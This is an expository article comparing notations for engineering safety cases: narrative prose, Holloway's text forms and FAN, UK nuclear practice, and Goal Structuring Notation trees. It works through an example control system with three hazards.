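# Notations for safety arguments: narrative prose, Claims-Argument-Evidence and eliminative argumentation compared

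## What a safety argument must show

A safety case is a written argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers prepare safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and oil platforms, and since 2024 researchers have also written them for the most capable AI models. An assurance case is the same kind of document for any critical property, such as security or reliability. The argument can be an essay, a diagram in which claims branch downward until they reach the evidence, or, in eliminative argumentation, a list of reasons to doubt that the system is safe, with grounds for dismissing each one. In any of these forms, someone other than the author must be able to find the argument's flaws.

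The UK Ministry of Defence, in *Safety Case*, asks for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that holds for a given application in a given operating environment. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, explains a similar definition word by word. He writes "acceptably" safe because absolute safety cannot be achieved, so whoever writes the safety case has to compare the remaining risk with what is considered tolerable. He includes the context because almost any system becomes dangerous in the wrong use, and as an example he asks the reader to consider arguing that a house brick is safe. The "system" may be a network of pipes, a piece of software or a set of operating procedures.

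Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traces safety cases to a series of industrial accidents, most of them British. The British nuclear industry adopted them after the 1957 Windscale accident, and 1965 legislation made them compulsory there. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that those who create risks should be responsible for controlling them, and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods open. Accidents at chemical plants in Flixborough, where 28 people died in 1974, and Seveso in Italy pushed European regulators towards the same approach. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry. Reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade, though it is unclear how much of the fall was due to safety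 cases. Operators, who could once claim safety by complying with the regulator's requirements, now have to supply the argument themselves. Its readers are the system's designers and safety engineers, independent assessors, and the authority that grants or refuses approval.

### Claims, evidence and warrants

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, for example that a train's brakes will stop it within 400 metres. The top claim is the one the whole case must establish. Authors support it with narrower claims, and support those with still narrower ones, until each rests on evidence that a person can inspect, such as a test report, a calculation or a record of years in service.

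A warrant is the reason why the evidence or subclaims support the claim above them. Suppose the evidence is a report that the train stopped in 380 metres on a dry track. The warrant must then give a reason to think the result carries over to the tracks, loads and weather in which the train will run. The word comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who studied how people argue outside formal logic in the 1950s. Rushby notes that engineers now tend to call the warrant "the argument", a term older writers used for the claim, evidence and warrant together.

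Many safety arguments are about hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a factory press closing while the operator's hands are inside it. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A safety case can therefore allow a minor hazard to occur now and then, but it must show that a hazard that would kill many people is almost impossible.

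Authors leave out warrants more often than evidence. Kelly, who had reviewed a number of safety cases, describes documents with hundreds of pages of failure analysis and very little on how it bears on the safety objectives, so the reader has to guess at the argument. Holloway, in the NASA working paper *Safety Case Notations*, calls evidence without an argument "unexplained". A reader may learn that engineers ran four thousand tests and still not know whether any covered the failure that could kill someone. If an argument has no evidence, the reader can follow every step but has no reason to believe the statements it rests on. Kelly concludes that a company may have no safety case even if it has a document with the title "Safety Case".

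### Deductive and inductive steps

In a deductive step, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. For example, all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal. In an inductive step, the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Rushby borrows an example from Toulmin in which hardly any Swedes are Roman Catholics and Peterson is a Swede, so Peterson is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic, although he could be.

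Holloway thinks that safety arguments are "rarely, if ever, deductive", and the reasons are practical. Testers cannot try every path through a program of even moderate size. Nobody knows everything about the environment in which a system will operate. Engineers can describe how they searched for hazards, but they cannot prove that they found them all. They must also always judge how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim about the world.

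Rushby would allow inductive steps only at the bottom of the argument, where evidence supports a claim, and would make every step from subclaims to a higher claim deductive. A reviewer can check a deductive step by asking whether the claim must be true if the subclaims are. An inductive step leaves a gap. An author who knows what would fill the gap should add it as another subclaim, and one who does not know cannot estimate how large the gap is.

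Philosophers of science object that an author who adds every condition they can think of has not shown that there are no others. For example, the law that a metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in temperature fails if someone has encased part of the bar in rigid material or is hammering one end flat, and the list of such exceptions is endless. Rushby grants that an unknown condition can always remain, but doubts that calling every step inductive for that reason is useful. He also admits that his proposal is radical and that nobody yet knows whether it is feasible.

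The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), defines an assurance case as giving a "convincing and sound argument". A note explains soundness in the deductive sense, meaning that the premises are true and the conclusion necessarily follows from them. Few real cases could meet that definition if a regulator read it literally. The standard itself lists places where uncertainty can enter an argument, including the inference from supporting claims, the relevance of the context and the trustworthiness of the evidence.

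There is no generally accepted way to measure how well an inductive argument supports its conclusion, so people have to judge it. Their judgement is open to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes or wants to show. The people who write a safety case usually want the system to go into service, and may have spent years building it. Rushby thinks the best remedy is scrutiny by many reviewers with different points of view, but he worries that a case written for a single system will have few readers apart from its developers and the regulator. Deductive steps leave less room for bias, but reviewers can still misjudge them. Rushby cites an argument that many university students wrongly accept as valid: all roses are flowers, some flowers fade quickly, therefore some roses fade quickly.

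### A control system with three hazards

Holloway took a diagram of a short safety argument, adapted from one by John McDermid, and wrote it out in five text-based forms, including ordinary prose. The argument concerns a control system, but he does not say what it controls. It is small enough to remember in full and has enough parts to show how the notations differ.

The top claim is that the control system is acceptably safe, given a definition of "acceptably safe". Two claims support it: that the developers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all identified hazards, and that they have developed the software to the integrity levels appropriate to those hazards. The argument relies on three background documents: guidelines for the integrity levels (reference X), a functional hazard analysis that identified the hazards (reference Y), and targets for how often each kind of hazard may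 occur (reference Z).

| Part of the system | What the argument has to establish | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard H1 | The hazard can no longer occur | Formal verification |
| Hazard H2 (catastrophic) | Probability below one in a million per year | Fault tree analysis |
| Hazard H3 (major) | Probability below one in a thousand per year | Fault tree analysis |
| Primary protection system | Software developed to integrity level 4 | Records of the development process |
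| Secondary protection system | Software developed to integrity level 2 | Records of the development process |

Formal verification proves mathematically that a description of the system has a stated property, but the step from evidence to claim is still inductive. Rushby points out that a reviewer must still ask whether the description matches the program that runs, whether the formally stated property means what the engineers think it means, and whether the proof software works.

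In fault tree analysis, an engineer starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it. The engineer can then calculate the event's probability from the probabilities of the faults. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) cautions that a tree covers only the faults that the analyst judges realistic, and that one manufacturing defect can disable a whole set of identical parts together.

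Invented numbers show how much this can matter for H2. Suppose the hazard occurs only if two identical valves fail in the same year, and each has a one in two thousand chance of failing that year. If the failures are independent, the probability of both is one in four million, well inside the limit. But suppose there is also a one in a hundred thousand chance per year that a shared defect disables both valves. The true probability is then about ten times the limit. An analyst who did not think of the shared defect would still report one in four million without making any mistake in the calculation.

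An integrity level is a grade for how dependably a safety function must work. The IEC's scheme, which the OPC Foundation reproduces, has four levels, and level 4 is the most demanding. The grades help with software, whose failures are hard to quantify. Engineers can measure how fast hardware wears out, but a design mistake is there from the start, and the IEC accepts that the probability of failures from such mistakes cannot in general be quantified. Its standard therefore lets developers claim that they have met the target for a safety function if they have met all of the standard's requirements, including those for avoiding and controlling design faults. This is evidence about how people made the software, and Kelly reports that engineers typically regard arguments from process as weaker than arguments from the product.

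The argument has at least two gaps. The claim about hazards covers only "identified" hazards, while the top claim is about safety without that restriction, so the top claim depends on whether the hazard analysis missed a fourth hazard. The second gap concerns the integrity levels. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) contains an example with the same two protection systems at the same two levels, and notes that a reader could reasonably question whether anyone has shown those levels to suit the hazards. The process records can show that the primary system reached level 4, but not whether level 4 was the right choice.

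### What to ask of a notation

Changing the notation would not close either opening, though it can make an opening easier or harder to notice. SCSC state that using Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which draws the argument as a tree, does not establish that the argument is true. ISO/IEC/IEEE prescribe no notation, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* says that safety cases in other forms are not necessarily inferior.

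How much weight that deserves depends on the purpose. Holloway asks whether it is worse for an argument to fail to convince people of a true claim or to convince them of a false one. The first may keep a sound product off the market, and the second may kill people. He also asks who the audience is, and whether ease of writing matters more than ease of reading, checking or maintenance. A form that suits the engineer who drafts the case may not suit an assessor who has two weeks to check it for mistakes.

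For the control system, the comparison comes down to these questions:

- Does the notation show the structure? A reader should be able to start at "the control system is acceptably safe" and trace a path to the fault tree for H2 without reconstructing the argument.
- Does it show the warrants? There should be an obvious place for the reason why level 4 suits the primary protection system, and a reader should notice if that place is empty.
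- Does it show the doubts? If an engineer suspects a fourth hazard or a defect common to both valves, the suspicion needs somewhere to go, along with a record of whether anyone has dealt with it.
- Does it show the strength of support? A proof about H1 and a folder of process records for the secondary system are different kinds of evidence, and a notation that gives both the same symbol leaves the reader to work out the difference.
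- Can people read it and keep it up to date? ISO/IEC/IEEE expect developers to maintain the case as the system, its surroundings and its use change. When someone replaces a valve and redoes the fault tree, the next engineer has to be able to find every claim that relied on the old one.

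## Safety arguments written as prose or structured text

Readers of an essay have to identify claims and their supporting evidence from ordinary grammar, because no symbols mark the claims and no lines connect them to the evidence. Words such as "because", "since" and "therefore" mark the inferences. The order of the paragraphs suggests which claims belong together, cross-references point to evidence that is too long to include, and each qualification appears in the sentence it limits. The short essay below presents the control-system argument, with the words that mark its inferences in bold.

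> The control system is acceptably safe, on the agreed definition, **because** its developers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all identified hazards **and** have built the software to the integrity levels that those hazards require. The hazard analysis (reference Y) found three hazards. Formal verification **shows that** H1 can no longer occur. Fault tree analysis puts the probability of H2 below one in a million per year. **Since** that is the limit for a catastrophic hazard (reference Z), H2 is sufficiently mitigated. **Likewise**, the probability of H3 is below the limit of one in a thousand per year for a major hazard. The developers have **therefore** eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all three. For these hazards, the guidelines (reference X) require integrity level 4 in the primary protection system and level 2 in the secondary. The development records **show that** both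 systems meet their levels.

"Because" introduces the support for the top claim, and "and" shows that the claim needs both parts of that support. "Therefore" marks the step from three separate hazards to all of them. "Likewise" is vaguer, since the reader must guess that the evidence about H3 is also a fault tree analysis.

The essay uses "shows that" to go from a piece of evidence to a claim, without explaining why a proof about a description of the system should hold for the program that runs. The sentence is still grammatically complete, so someone reading at normal speed is unlikely to stop and ask for the warrant.

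The word "identified" is just as easy to overlook. If an editor deleted it, the first sentence would mean that no hazards remained, though the evidence would be the same. In *Measurement + Control*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Squair (2013) praises American contractors for keeping such qualifications. The reports he had reviewed always stated that the contractor had eliminated or controlled the hazards identified in the report, and did not call the system safe.

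### Holloway's five text forms

In 2008, Holloway wrote his five versions of the argument for people who, like him, find words easier to follow than diagrams. The H2 branch alone shows how they differ.

| Form | The branch about H2, in paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Normal prose | We know that H2 is sufficiently mitigated because fault tree analysis puts its probability below one in a million per year, and that is the limit for a catastrophic hazard. |
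| Structured prose | The evidence that H2 is sufficiently mitigated is a fault tree analysis. The justification for using this evidence is the limit for catastrophic hazards. |
| Argument outline | Claim 1.1.2: H2 has a probability below one in a million per year. Justification 1.1.2: the limit for catastrophic hazards. Evidence 1.1.2: fault tree analysis. |
| Two-column proof | Line 2: H2's probability is below one in a million (reason: fault tree analysis). Line 3: one in a million is the limit (reason: given). Line 4: H2 is mitigated (reason: lines 2 and 3). |
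| LISP-style list | `(claim H2OK (justification CatHaz) (evidence FTA))` |

Normal prose gives the author the most freedom but helps the reader least. In his own prose version, Holloway writes that all identified hazards have been "identified or sufficiently mitigated", but he must have meant "eliminated or sufficiently mitigated". As printed, the statement would be true even if nobody had done anything about the hazards.

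In structured prose, the author still writes full sentences but must label the critical parts with words such as "claim", "evidence", "context" and "justification". This makes the sentences repetitive but omissions easier to see. For example, Holloway gives a justification for the evidence about H2 and H3, but none for the formal verification of H1 or for the process records.

The outline adds numbers and indentation. Claim 1.1.2 belongs under claim 1.1, so a reader can trace H2 to the top of the argument without interpreting any connectives. The outline has no connected sentences, and a document that supports two branches has to appear in both. Holloway lists the hazard analysis under both claim 1.1 and claim 1.2, noting the second time that it is the same one. He also drops the statement that H2 is sufficiently mitigated and leaves only its probability, which the reader has to combine with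 the limit.

The two-column proof follows the layout of school geometry, with statements on the left and reasons on the right. Holloway writes "establish" instead of "prove" because he regards safety arguments as inductive. Since every statement needs a reason, the proof spells out a step that is only implied in his prose version, which mentions "the required" level 4 in passing. In the proof, a separate numbered line states that the primary system's hazards require level 4, and the reason given is the guidelines together with the hazard list. An assessor who doubts the choice of level 4 can challenge that line.

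The proof also contains a slip in its concluding line about hazards, which should rest on H1, H2 and H3. Holloway cites only the lines for H2 and H3, along with the hazard list. A reader or a simple program could catch this by comparing line numbers, without knowing anything about the system. To catch the slip in the prose version, a reader has to think about what the sentence means. Two slips in a working paper are weak evidence about notations in general, but they show what kind of checking each form allows.

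The LISP-style list uses the nested brackets of the programming language LISP. Whatever comes first in a bracket applies to everything inside it, so the list shows exactly which parts of the argument each background document applies to. The hazard analysis applies to both main branches, the frequency targets only to the branch about hazards, and the integrity-level guidelines only to the branch about software. A computer can process such a list easily, but a person has to look up what `H2OK` and `CatHaz` stand for. The list also omits the figure of one in a million. Both H2 and H3 rest on evidence called `FTA`, so the list does not show whether the engineers did one fault tree analysis or two.

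Holloway did not test any of these forms on readers, and he thought that designing a fair experiment would be very difficult.

### Templates and keyphrases

NASA's *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined* (Heavner and Holloway, 2017) describes two text forms, monograph and tabular, each with four sections. The first section states the top-level conclusion and the assumptions behind the whole argument. The second is an indented list of all the lower conclusions, the third is the argument itself, and the fourth is a glossary. The list runs from the top down, but the argument runs from the bottom up so that readers see the support for a statement before they have to rely on it.

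In the monograph form, the author argues for each conclusion in a short paragraph based on a template. One template reads, in outline, "By applying this warrant to this evidence, we conclude this." Another leaves out the warrant: "Based on examination of this evidence, we conclude this." The tabular form puts the same content in three columns for the label, conclusion and argument. Heavner and Holloway point out that readers who already believe a conclusion can skip the third column. This saves time, but an assessor who does it is giving in to confirmation bias.

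Their advice draws on studies of how people learn from text. Readers who know little about a subject benefit from a fully explicit text, which favours the monograph, while knowledgeable readers learn more when they have to fill in some steps themselves, which favours the table. But an assessor is checking an argument, not studying a subject, and the steps that a knowledgeable reader fills in from memory may be the ones that the author got wrong.

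Heavner and Holloway also wrote out the control-system example, in the version from the GSN standard. In the monograph they explicitly assume that all software hazards have been identified, and they take as given that the choice of integrity levels is correct and complete. They give no support for either statement, but an assessor can see what to ask about. The example also shows how wording can change when a text repeats a claim. The assumption covers "all software hazards" in the monograph and "all hazards" in the table. One heading reads "All identified hazards have been eliminated", but the paragraph below it argues only that they have been eliminated or sufficiently mitigated, and H2 and H3 can still occur.

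The two researchers do not know whether either form is easier to write, understand or assess. They sketched an experiment to test this, using two safe and two unsafe systems. Each system would have a compelling and an unconvincing argument, and each argument would be written in three notations. This gives 24 arguments, or 144 variations when each assessor reads two arguments and the assessors have three levels of experience. If that were too many, they would keep only the compelling arguments, because a compelling argument for an unsafe system is the worst combination.

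Holloway's most developed text form is the Friendly Argument Notation (FAN), which he published in 2020 and revised three years later. Instead of templates, it has fixed phrases that open each part of an argument. Holloway (2023), in *The Friendly Argument Notation (FAN)*, gives rules under which the branch about H2 could look like this, using the two valves imagined earlier:

```
Believing
    H2 is sufficiently mitigated
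is justified by applying
    the rule that a hazard below its <limit> is sufficiently mitigated
to these premises
    H2 is a catastrophic hazard
    The <limit> for a catastrophic hazard is one in a million per year
    Fault tree analysis puts H2 below one in a million per year
with these bindings
    <limit> : the highest tolerable frequency, listed in reference Z
unless
    A shared defect can disable both valves
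```

The text after "is justified by applying" is the warrant. The author can write "is required by" instead of "is justified by" to declare the step deductive. In this example "justified" is the right word, because a fault tree analysis can be wrong. Under Rushby's proposal, the author would split the argument into a lower, inductive argument from the fault tree to the probability of H2, and a deductive one from that probability and the limit to the claim that H2 is sufficiently mitigated.

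Several rules deal with the weaknesses of ordinary prose. Every premise must be a statement that can be true or false, so an author cannot just list "the hazard analysis" and leave the reader to work out what it contributes. A defined term must keep the same definition throughout a document. The author can also label a statement and use the label wherever the statement recurs, which prevents the drift in Heavner and Holloway's headings. The word "unless" introduces a reason to doubt the conclusion, so the author can use it to record the suspicion about the valves, but the rules do not require an author to look for such reasons.

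The 2023 revision no longer requires authors to state their reasoning every time. They may now write "is justified by these premises" and go straight to the list. This makes short arguments easier to read, but authors can again leave out a warrant without breaking any rule. Holloway knows of at least five organisations that use FAN internally, but their work is proprietary, so outsiders cannot judge how well it works for them.

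### The case against prose, and the reply

Before researchers at York developed GSN, industry relied almost exclusively on narrative text, according to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*. The university says the resulting arguments were unclear, hard to understand and poorly structured. It was describing the impact of its own research and had reason to stress the faults of the older practice, but the control-system example supports these criticisms.

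In Holloway's prose version, fault tree analysis shows that the probability of H3 is less than the figure permitted for a major hazard. That figure comes from reference Z, which the sentence does not mention, so a hasty reader could conclude that the fault tree established the figure too. If the regulator lowers the figure, an engineer who searches the text for "reference Z" will find the paragraph that introduces the hazards but miss the sentence that has become false.

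If a fourth hazard were found, the engineer would have to correct the word "three", add a paragraph about the new hazard, and reconsider the integrity levels, which rest on the same hazard analysis but come four paragraphs later. In a real safety case the two passages may be in different volumes. Kelly and McDermid note in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* that new regulations, new evidence and design changes can challenge a safety argument while the system is in operation, and that many safety engineers have difficulty keeping up. They describe this as a problem for safety cases in general. Prose makes it worse, because the wording of a sentence may be the only sign that one claim depends on another.

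Fluent writing can also hide a weak argument. Squair considers safety cases inherently vulnerable to the narrative fallacy, the tendency to accept a coherent story as an explanation. He says this of safety cases in every form, but a skilled prose writer can hide a missing step more easily than someone filling in a table.

Holloway defends prose by pointing to law and philosophy, which both depend on careful argument. Court opinions, legal briefs and philosophical books consist almost entirely of ordinary text. Researchers have proposed diagrams for both fields, but few lawyers or philosophers have adopted them. This is good evidence that prose can express a complicated argument, but weaker evidence that it suits safety cases. Opposing lawyers look for mistakes in a legal brief, and rival philosophers do the same with a published argument. Rushby warns that a safety case may have few such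 readers. Engineers also have to revise a safety case when the system changes, whereas judges don't have to keep old opinions up to date.

Prose also allows nuance, because one sentence can give a judgement, the reason for it and a limit on the evidence. For example, an engineer can write that a shared defect in the valves is unlikely because they come from different manufacturers, but that nobody has tested them together above 60 degrees. In a diagram, the engineer would have to split this information across several boxes or write the whole sentence as prose in one box.

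Holloway grants that writers can obscure an argument in prose but denies that they must. In an earlier study of fallacies in real safety arguments, the clearest safety case that he and his colleagues read was written in prose. He also finds that ordinary text editors and version control programs work well for FAN, which partly addresses the difficulty with changes. These programs show an engineer which words changed between two versions, but not which other claims depended on those words.

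### A prediction about text

Holloway ended his 2008 paper by saying he thought the safety community would eventually create and analyse safety cases mainly in some form of text, with diagrams in a supporting role. This has not happened among notations designed for safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes GSN as the most commonly used and gives Claims-Argument-Evidence, also a tree notation, as its other example. Users from universities and industry agreed the first version of the GSN standard between 2007 and 2011, and SCSC report that users have continued to revise it based on experience. By comparison, only five organisations are known to use FAN.

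Some authors still write safety arguments in plain prose without a notation, and a ranking of notations leaves them out. Frontier AI developers have published safety arguments as prose reports, and the British nuclear industry has relied on narrative documents for decades.

### Narrative safety cases in the nuclear industry

Nuclear safety cases have historically been descriptive text written to a template that changes only gradually. Brain (2012), in *Visual Representation of Safety Cases*, attributes this partly to a wish to keep changes to older safety cases small. A site may operate for decades, and its operator would have to re-examine much accepted work to rewrite the argument in a new notation. The format's survival is therefore weak evidence of whether it helps anyone find mistakes.

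The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) lets operators choose how to present a safety case. It expects a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence, but *Safety cases*, its current guide, tells inspectors not to insist on any particular approach or notation. A typical case is a hierarchy of documents. An overall safety report at the top contains the main claims and arguments and should make sense when read alone. Reports on individual facilities sit below it, followed by assessments of design and operation, and finally the test results, calculations and training records. Cross-references link the documents, and operators normally review the case at least every ten years.

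ONR's guide lists typical symptoms of problems in a structure of this size, including summary documents with too much detail, language that users cannot understand, and documents that do not work together. The guide also reproduces findings from Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, in which 14 service personnel died. Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases for bureaucratic length and impenetrable detail, and for sometimes being padded to give a report a "thud factor". The Nimrod safety case was fully accessible from only one computer terminal. He did not recommend diagrams as the solution, and he endorsed Kelly's warning that complex, colourful diagrams can make authors and readers overconfident.

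The British government has since taken up the complaint about paperwork. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that safety cases return to their original purpose as documents for operators to use, rather than paper exercises for regulatory approval. In June 2026 ONR replaced two guides with the current one, as it announced in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026). In the new guide, ONR also asks operators to disclose where they have used AI, including to draft text or compile arguments.

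Some operators combine prose with an explicit structure of claims. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), one of the guides the regulator has withdrawn, describes two ways to start. The safety case's author may begin with a single top claim, for example that it is safe to restart a reactor with its graphite in the present condition and run it for a set number of years. Lower claims then specify what "safe" and "present condition" mean. Alternatively, the author may begin with a small set of top claims, perhaps three to eight. The author can argue for the claims in text, in an explicit structure, or in both. The claims are often accompanied by a fault schedule, a table that lists each fault's frequency, consequences and protective measures.

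In a hybrid of this kind, claim 1.2 of the control-system case could state that H2 is sufficiently mitigated, with ordinary paragraphs beneath it discussing the valves. Every other document that relied on the claim would cite its number. After replacing a valve, an engineer could search for "1.2" to find each place to check, provided that earlier writers had remembered to cite it.

ONR thought explicit claim structures were better suited to engineering requirements than to complex safety analysis. It also warned that a detailed structure can add rigour but become too complicated to understand. It suggested that some operators might provide both a structured version and a textual one. They would then have to keep the two consistent.

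## Safety arguments drawn as trees in Goal Structuring Notation

In GSN, the most widely used tree notation, each claim has its own box, and arrows replace the "because" and "therefore" of an essay. Researchers at the University of York developed it in the early 1990s. According to the university, they first tried to apply Toulmin's analysis of arguments directly to industrial safety cases, but engineers wanted to present their reasoning at several levels of detail. So the researchers borrowed from requirements engineering the idea of breaking large goals into smaller ones, which is probably why claims in GSN are called "goals".

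### Six elements and two links

| Element | Symbol | Content | Example from the control system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The control system is acceptably safe |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the goals below support the goal above | Argument over all identified hazards |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Fault tree analysis |
| Context | Rounded box | A definition or a background document | The list of identified hazards |
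| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement deliberately left unsupported | None |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for a goal or strategy | One in a million per year is the limit for a catastrophic hazard |

Two kinds of arrow connect the elements. "Supported by" has a solid head and runs down from a claim to whatever supports it. "In context of" has a hollow head and usually runs sideways to a context, assumption or justification. An author can attach evidence (a solution) only to a goal, not to a strategy or to the argument in general. A context or assumption applies to everything below the box it is attached to, but a justification applies to that box alone.

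Strategies are optional. SCSC says that removing all of them should not affect the logic, because the goals contain the argument.

### The control system as a tree

The tree below follows Holloway's outline of the control-system argument. Indentation means "supported by", and a tilde marks an element linked by "in context of".

```
G1  The control system is acceptably safe
    ~ C1  Definition of "acceptably safe"
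    G2  The developers have eliminated or sufficiently
        mitigated all identified hazards
        ~ C2  Limits for each kind of hazard (reference Z)
        ~ C3  List of identified hazards (reference Y)
        S1  Argument over all identified hazards (H1, H2, H3)
            G4  H1 can no longer occur
                Sn1  Formal verification
            G5  H2 has a probability below one in a million per year
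                ~ J1  This is the limit for a catastrophic hazard
                Sn2  Fault tree analysis
            G6  H3 has a probability below one in a thousand per year
                ~ J2  This is the limit for a major hazard
                Sn3  Fault tree analysis
    G3  The developers built the software to the integrity
        levels appropriate to the hazards
        ~ C3  List of identified hazards (same box as above)
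        ~ C4  Guidelines for integrity levels (reference X)
        G7  The primary protection system meets level 4
            Sn4  Records of the development process
        G8  The secondary protection system meets level 2
            Sn5  Records of the development process
```

A reader starts at G1 and asks at each level why the claim should be true. G1 claims that the system is acceptably safe, which is true if G2 and G3 hold. G2 holds because the developers have dealt with each of three hazards, and a fault tree supports this claim for H2. SCSC treat the arrows from G1 to G2 and G3 as a single assertion that G2 and G3, if true, are enough to establish G1. That is close to the deductive step Rushby wants between claims, although SCSC also describe assurance arguments as generally inductive.

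An engineer can also read the tree upwards. After replacing a valve and redoing the fault tree for H2, the engineer follows the links from Sn2 up to G5, G2 and G1 to find the claims to reconsider. If the regulator lowers the limits in reference Z, the engineer checks the goals below C2. In the prose version, the engineer had to find the affected sentences by reading.

C3 appears twice here, but a drawing would show it as one box with two arrows leading to it, so a GSN diagram is not strictly a tree. SCSC allow a box to have several parents but forbid loops, which would let a claim support itself. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) lists shared boxes as one of the reasons such diagrams are harder to check than plain trees.

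### Turning the essay into a tree

SCSC recommend converting a written argument by highlighting the claims, evidence and assumptions in the text, working out the links between them, and then drawing the result. For the short essay about the control system, most of the work is making decisions that its author could avoid when writing it.

Each goal must contain exactly one claim, written as a full sentence. "The development records show that both systems meet their levels" contains two claims and the evidence for them, so it becomes G7 and G8, each with its own solution. The essay's "Likewise" is too vague for H3, because the author has to fill the circle below G6 and so must find out which analysis produced the figure. SCSC advises citing the relevant section of a document, so "fault tree analysis" is still too vague.

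Each claim also needs a parent. The essay states that the guidelines require level 4 in the primary protection system, but the tree above has no box for that claim. It shows the guidelines as context, followed by the claim that the system meets level 4. A faithful conversion would need another goal under G3, such as "G9: Level 4 is appropriate for the primary protection system." The author could instead record this as an assumption, which would mark it as unsupported, or put it in a context box, where it would look like background information.

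SCSC warn against misusing context in this way. In one of their examples, the goal is that a system's failure rate is below one in a million per year, and a context box states that the system has no common-mode failures (a single cause disabling several parts in the same way). They say this statement should be an assumption. The probability of H2 depends on a similar statement about the two valves, which an assessor is more likely to question if it is drawn as an assumption (an oval marked A).

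Finally, the author has to attach each piece of evidence to a particular claim. "Formal verification shows that H1 can no longer occur" becomes G4 with Sn1 beneath it, and an arrow replaces "shows that". Neither the arrow nor the words give a reason to think that a proof about a description of the program holds for the program that runs.

An author can supply part of that reason as extra goals. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy et al., 2025) argues that whenever a model of a system reaches an alarm, it eventually reaches a safe state. The evidence comes from model checking, in which a program searches the model's possible behaviour for violations of a formal specification. The paper puts three goals under the main claim: that the specification correctly expresses the property, that the search found no violations, and that finding none justifies concluding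 that there are none. If G4 had three such goals beneath it, an assessor could challenge each separately, but GSN also permits the version with a single circle.

### Unsupported claims and loose evidence

If the author adds G9 with nothing below it, that branch ends in a rectangle instead of a circle, which an assessor can spot without knowing anything about protection systems. An author who deliberately leaves a goal unfinished can mark it with a hollow diamond. *Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004), written for a military aircraft, explains similar marks with a small example. One is attached to a context box that reads "Appropriate = ?", and another to a goal that has no credible argument or evidence yet. In an essay, the word "appropriate" could easily have gone undefined.

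The tree also makes it easier to see evidence that supports none of the claims. Suppose the engineers have run the control system for two thousand hours without an accident. A sentence about this would fit almost anywhere in the essay and sound reassuring. In the tree, the test report must sit under a goal, and none of the existing goals fits. Two thousand hours is less than three months, far too short to support a probability of one in a million per year. The author must either write a more modest claim and work out what it contributes to G2, or leave the report out.

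SCSC point out that software may be able to do some of these checks, since they concern only the structure of the diagram. A program can look for goals without support, evidence without a role, disconnected fragments and circular arguments.

### What a neat tree can hide

S1 lists the hazards to argue over but, like the essay, gives no reason to think the list is complete. If there were a fourth hazard, in which a software update left both protection systems switched off, G2 and G3 could still be true but G1 would be false. The diagram would still look correct, because every branch would end in a circle and nobody would have drawn a branch for the missing hazard.

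SCSC show two ways to state explicitly that all credible hazards have been identified. In one example, this is an assumption beside the strategy. In another, a similar statement is a goal, so the author has to support it. For the control system, the evidence could include the method of the hazard analysis, the qualifications of the people who did it, and a comparison with accidents in similar systems. This evidence would not prove that the list is complete, but an assessor could use it to judge how thorough the search was. Holloway's outline has neither the assumption nor the goal, and it is still correct GSN.

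A comparison that SCSC use to explain strategies shows the same problem. They liken a strategy to a note between two lines of algebra, such as "divide both sides by y":

3xy³ + 2x²y² + 5xy = 17y

3xy² + 2x²y + 5x = 17

The note explains what the author did, but the step is valid only if y is not zero, a condition SCSC do not mention. If y is zero, the first equation is true for every x, while the second requires x to be 3.4. A reader who sees a sensible description of a step may not ask when it fails.

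Authors can also hide claims inside a strategy. If S1 read "Argument over all identified hazards, which are independent of each other", the independence of the hazards would be an unsupported claim. The SCSC calls such strategies "load-bearing" and lists them as a common mistake. Another common mistake is the "essay in the box", a whole paragraph put into one element, which brings back the problems of prose.

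GSN draws every piece of evidence as the same circle, regardless of its strength or relevance. SCSC give the deliberately absurd argument that a system is safe because the sky is blue. In GSN, this would be a rectangle with a circle below it, and it would pass every structural check. SCSC therefore place those checks early in a review, after the assessor has understood the argument. The assessor must then use knowledge of the system to judge whether the author has explained enough and, finally, whether the evidence covers the claim, bears on it directly, and comes from independent sources.

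The UK Ministry of Defence warns that a poorly applied tree may give an "unrealistic impression of rigour", and that omissions are harder to find than faults in what the author included. After the Nimrod crash, Charles Haddon-Cave worried that an author who starts with the conclusion, such as the goal "the aircraft is acceptably safe", may look only for support. But he considered GSN a useful way to present a complex safety argument. The notation has an extension for recording challenges to a claim, but authors can draw a complete tree without using it.

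### Trees with hundreds of boxes

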